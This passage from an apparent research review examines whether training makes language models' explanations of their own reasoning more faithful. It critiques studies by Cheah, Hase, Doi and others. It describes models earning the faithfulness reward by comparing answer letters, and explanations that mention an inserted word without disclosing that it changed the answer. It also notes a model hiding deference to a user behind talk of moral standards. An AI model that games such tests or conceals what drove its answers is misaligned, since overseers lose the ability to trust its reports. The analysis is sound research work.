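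A simple rule could account for this. Because the suggested answers were always wrong, the suggestion probably changed the model's answer if the two match, and probably didn't if they differ. Both answers are in the text by the time the model writes its explanation, so it can score well by comparing two letters, without any information about how it reached its answer. The same comparison works on any multiple-choice dataset, but no such rule exists for random words.

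In Cheah and colleagues' table, Llama scored 0.178 on random words after training on suggested answers. Training on random words raised its score on suggested answers only from 0.038 to 0.057. Cheah and colleagues mistakenly describe 0.178 as the score on suggested answers after training on random words, and therefore think that Llama learned something more general. Qwen's results show no clear transfer in either direction on the original datasets.

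One of their examples shows how a model can earn the reward without disclosing what changed its answer. The question is what Remy, who is in a hurry, will do after briefly giving directions. Llama originally chose "give directions in an organized fashion". After the researchers inserted the nonsense word "tutorially" before "organized", it chose a different option. The trained model explained that Remy would be concise, without worrying about organising the directions in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the reward because it mentions the inserted word, but it doesn't tell a reader that the word changed the answer.

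The researchers also balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer, which raises the phi-CCT. A hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent give a phi-CCT of 0.60 on balanced data, but would give only about 0.17 if answers changed as rarely as Qwen 2.5 72B's did on ComVE.

Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the change in accuracy or score plausibility. They also used answers collected before training to decide which insertions had mattered, and didn't update those answers as the model changed. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores are based on the old answers or new ones. If the scores are based on the old answers, they partly measure how well the trained model explains decisions it might no longer make.

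### More faithful, or only better at the test?

A model that had learned to report its own reasons in general should improve on tests it wasn't trained for. The evidence that this happens is mixed. Hase and Potts found gains on new cues and new datasets, but not on a different kind of question. Cheah and colleagues found no convincing transfer between random words and suggested answers. Sun and colleagues found that a gain on one test of dependence doesn't reliably bring a gain on another.

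The best evidence of transfer comes from Doi and colleagues, whose models improved on kinds of explanation they hadn't been trained on. A model trained only to name an important word also became better at rewriting a sentence to change its own answer. The ability to name important words also transferred to new tasks. Training on sentiment raised the larger model's score by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics. It named words that suited each task, such as "hate" and "not" for sentiment and "Iraq" and "Google" for news.

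Even this improvement may not reflect self-knowledge, because "hate" matters to almost any model that classifies sentiment. The models may have learned which words are usually decisive, which a good outside observer could also learn. Training one model on the words that mattered most to another would help test this. If it improved just as much, the improvement would not depend on anything particular to the model it was explaining.

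Training can also make an explanation faithful by changing how the model decides. In the doughnut example, the trained model first judges the act, then states that it will defer to the user, and then answers. Because it writes those words before the answer, they may now help produce it. The model may have learned a new way of reaching such answers that matches its description, rather than discovered how it used to reach them. That would be good enough for someone who checks its reasoning for undue deference, but it would not show that the model can report on processes it hasn't learned to write out.

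Post-hoc explanations can't become faithful in this way, because the model writes them after it has answered. That may be one reason the results of Cheah and colleagues on random words carried over so poorly.

### What this does to the proposed causes

Comparisons between weak and strong models fit the idea that greater ability improves all three properties together. But in these experiments, higher accuracy did not by itself make explanations more faithful, and disclosure improved when researchers rewarded it. Disclosure may still be easier to train into a strong model, as the larger gain for Qwen3 235B suggests.

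The erasure experiment directly supports the idea that strong models hold the steps in their weights, at least for questions that depend on facts. This idea can explain why removing the written steps often doesn't change the answer, since a model that recalls Egypt and Cairo without writing them down doesn't need the text. It doesn't explain why a model leaves out a hint that decided its answer, as when it defers to a user but writes about moral standards.

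Some of the apparent effect of training may come from how the tests score faithfulness. A model scores lower on RFEval when it rejects a false argument, and lower on Doi and colleagues' test when it becomes surer of an answer. A more accurate model might do both more often, so faithfulness scores could fall as accuracy rises even if the explanations are no less faithful.

The claim about human approval remains largely untested, because none of these four studies varied how much the training rewarded convincing explanations. However, the large gains from rewarding disclosure suggest that earlier training had given models little reason to disclose. On whether faithful explanations must be less convincing, the only ratings from before and after comparable training come from the three graduate students in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, and their average rating barely changed.
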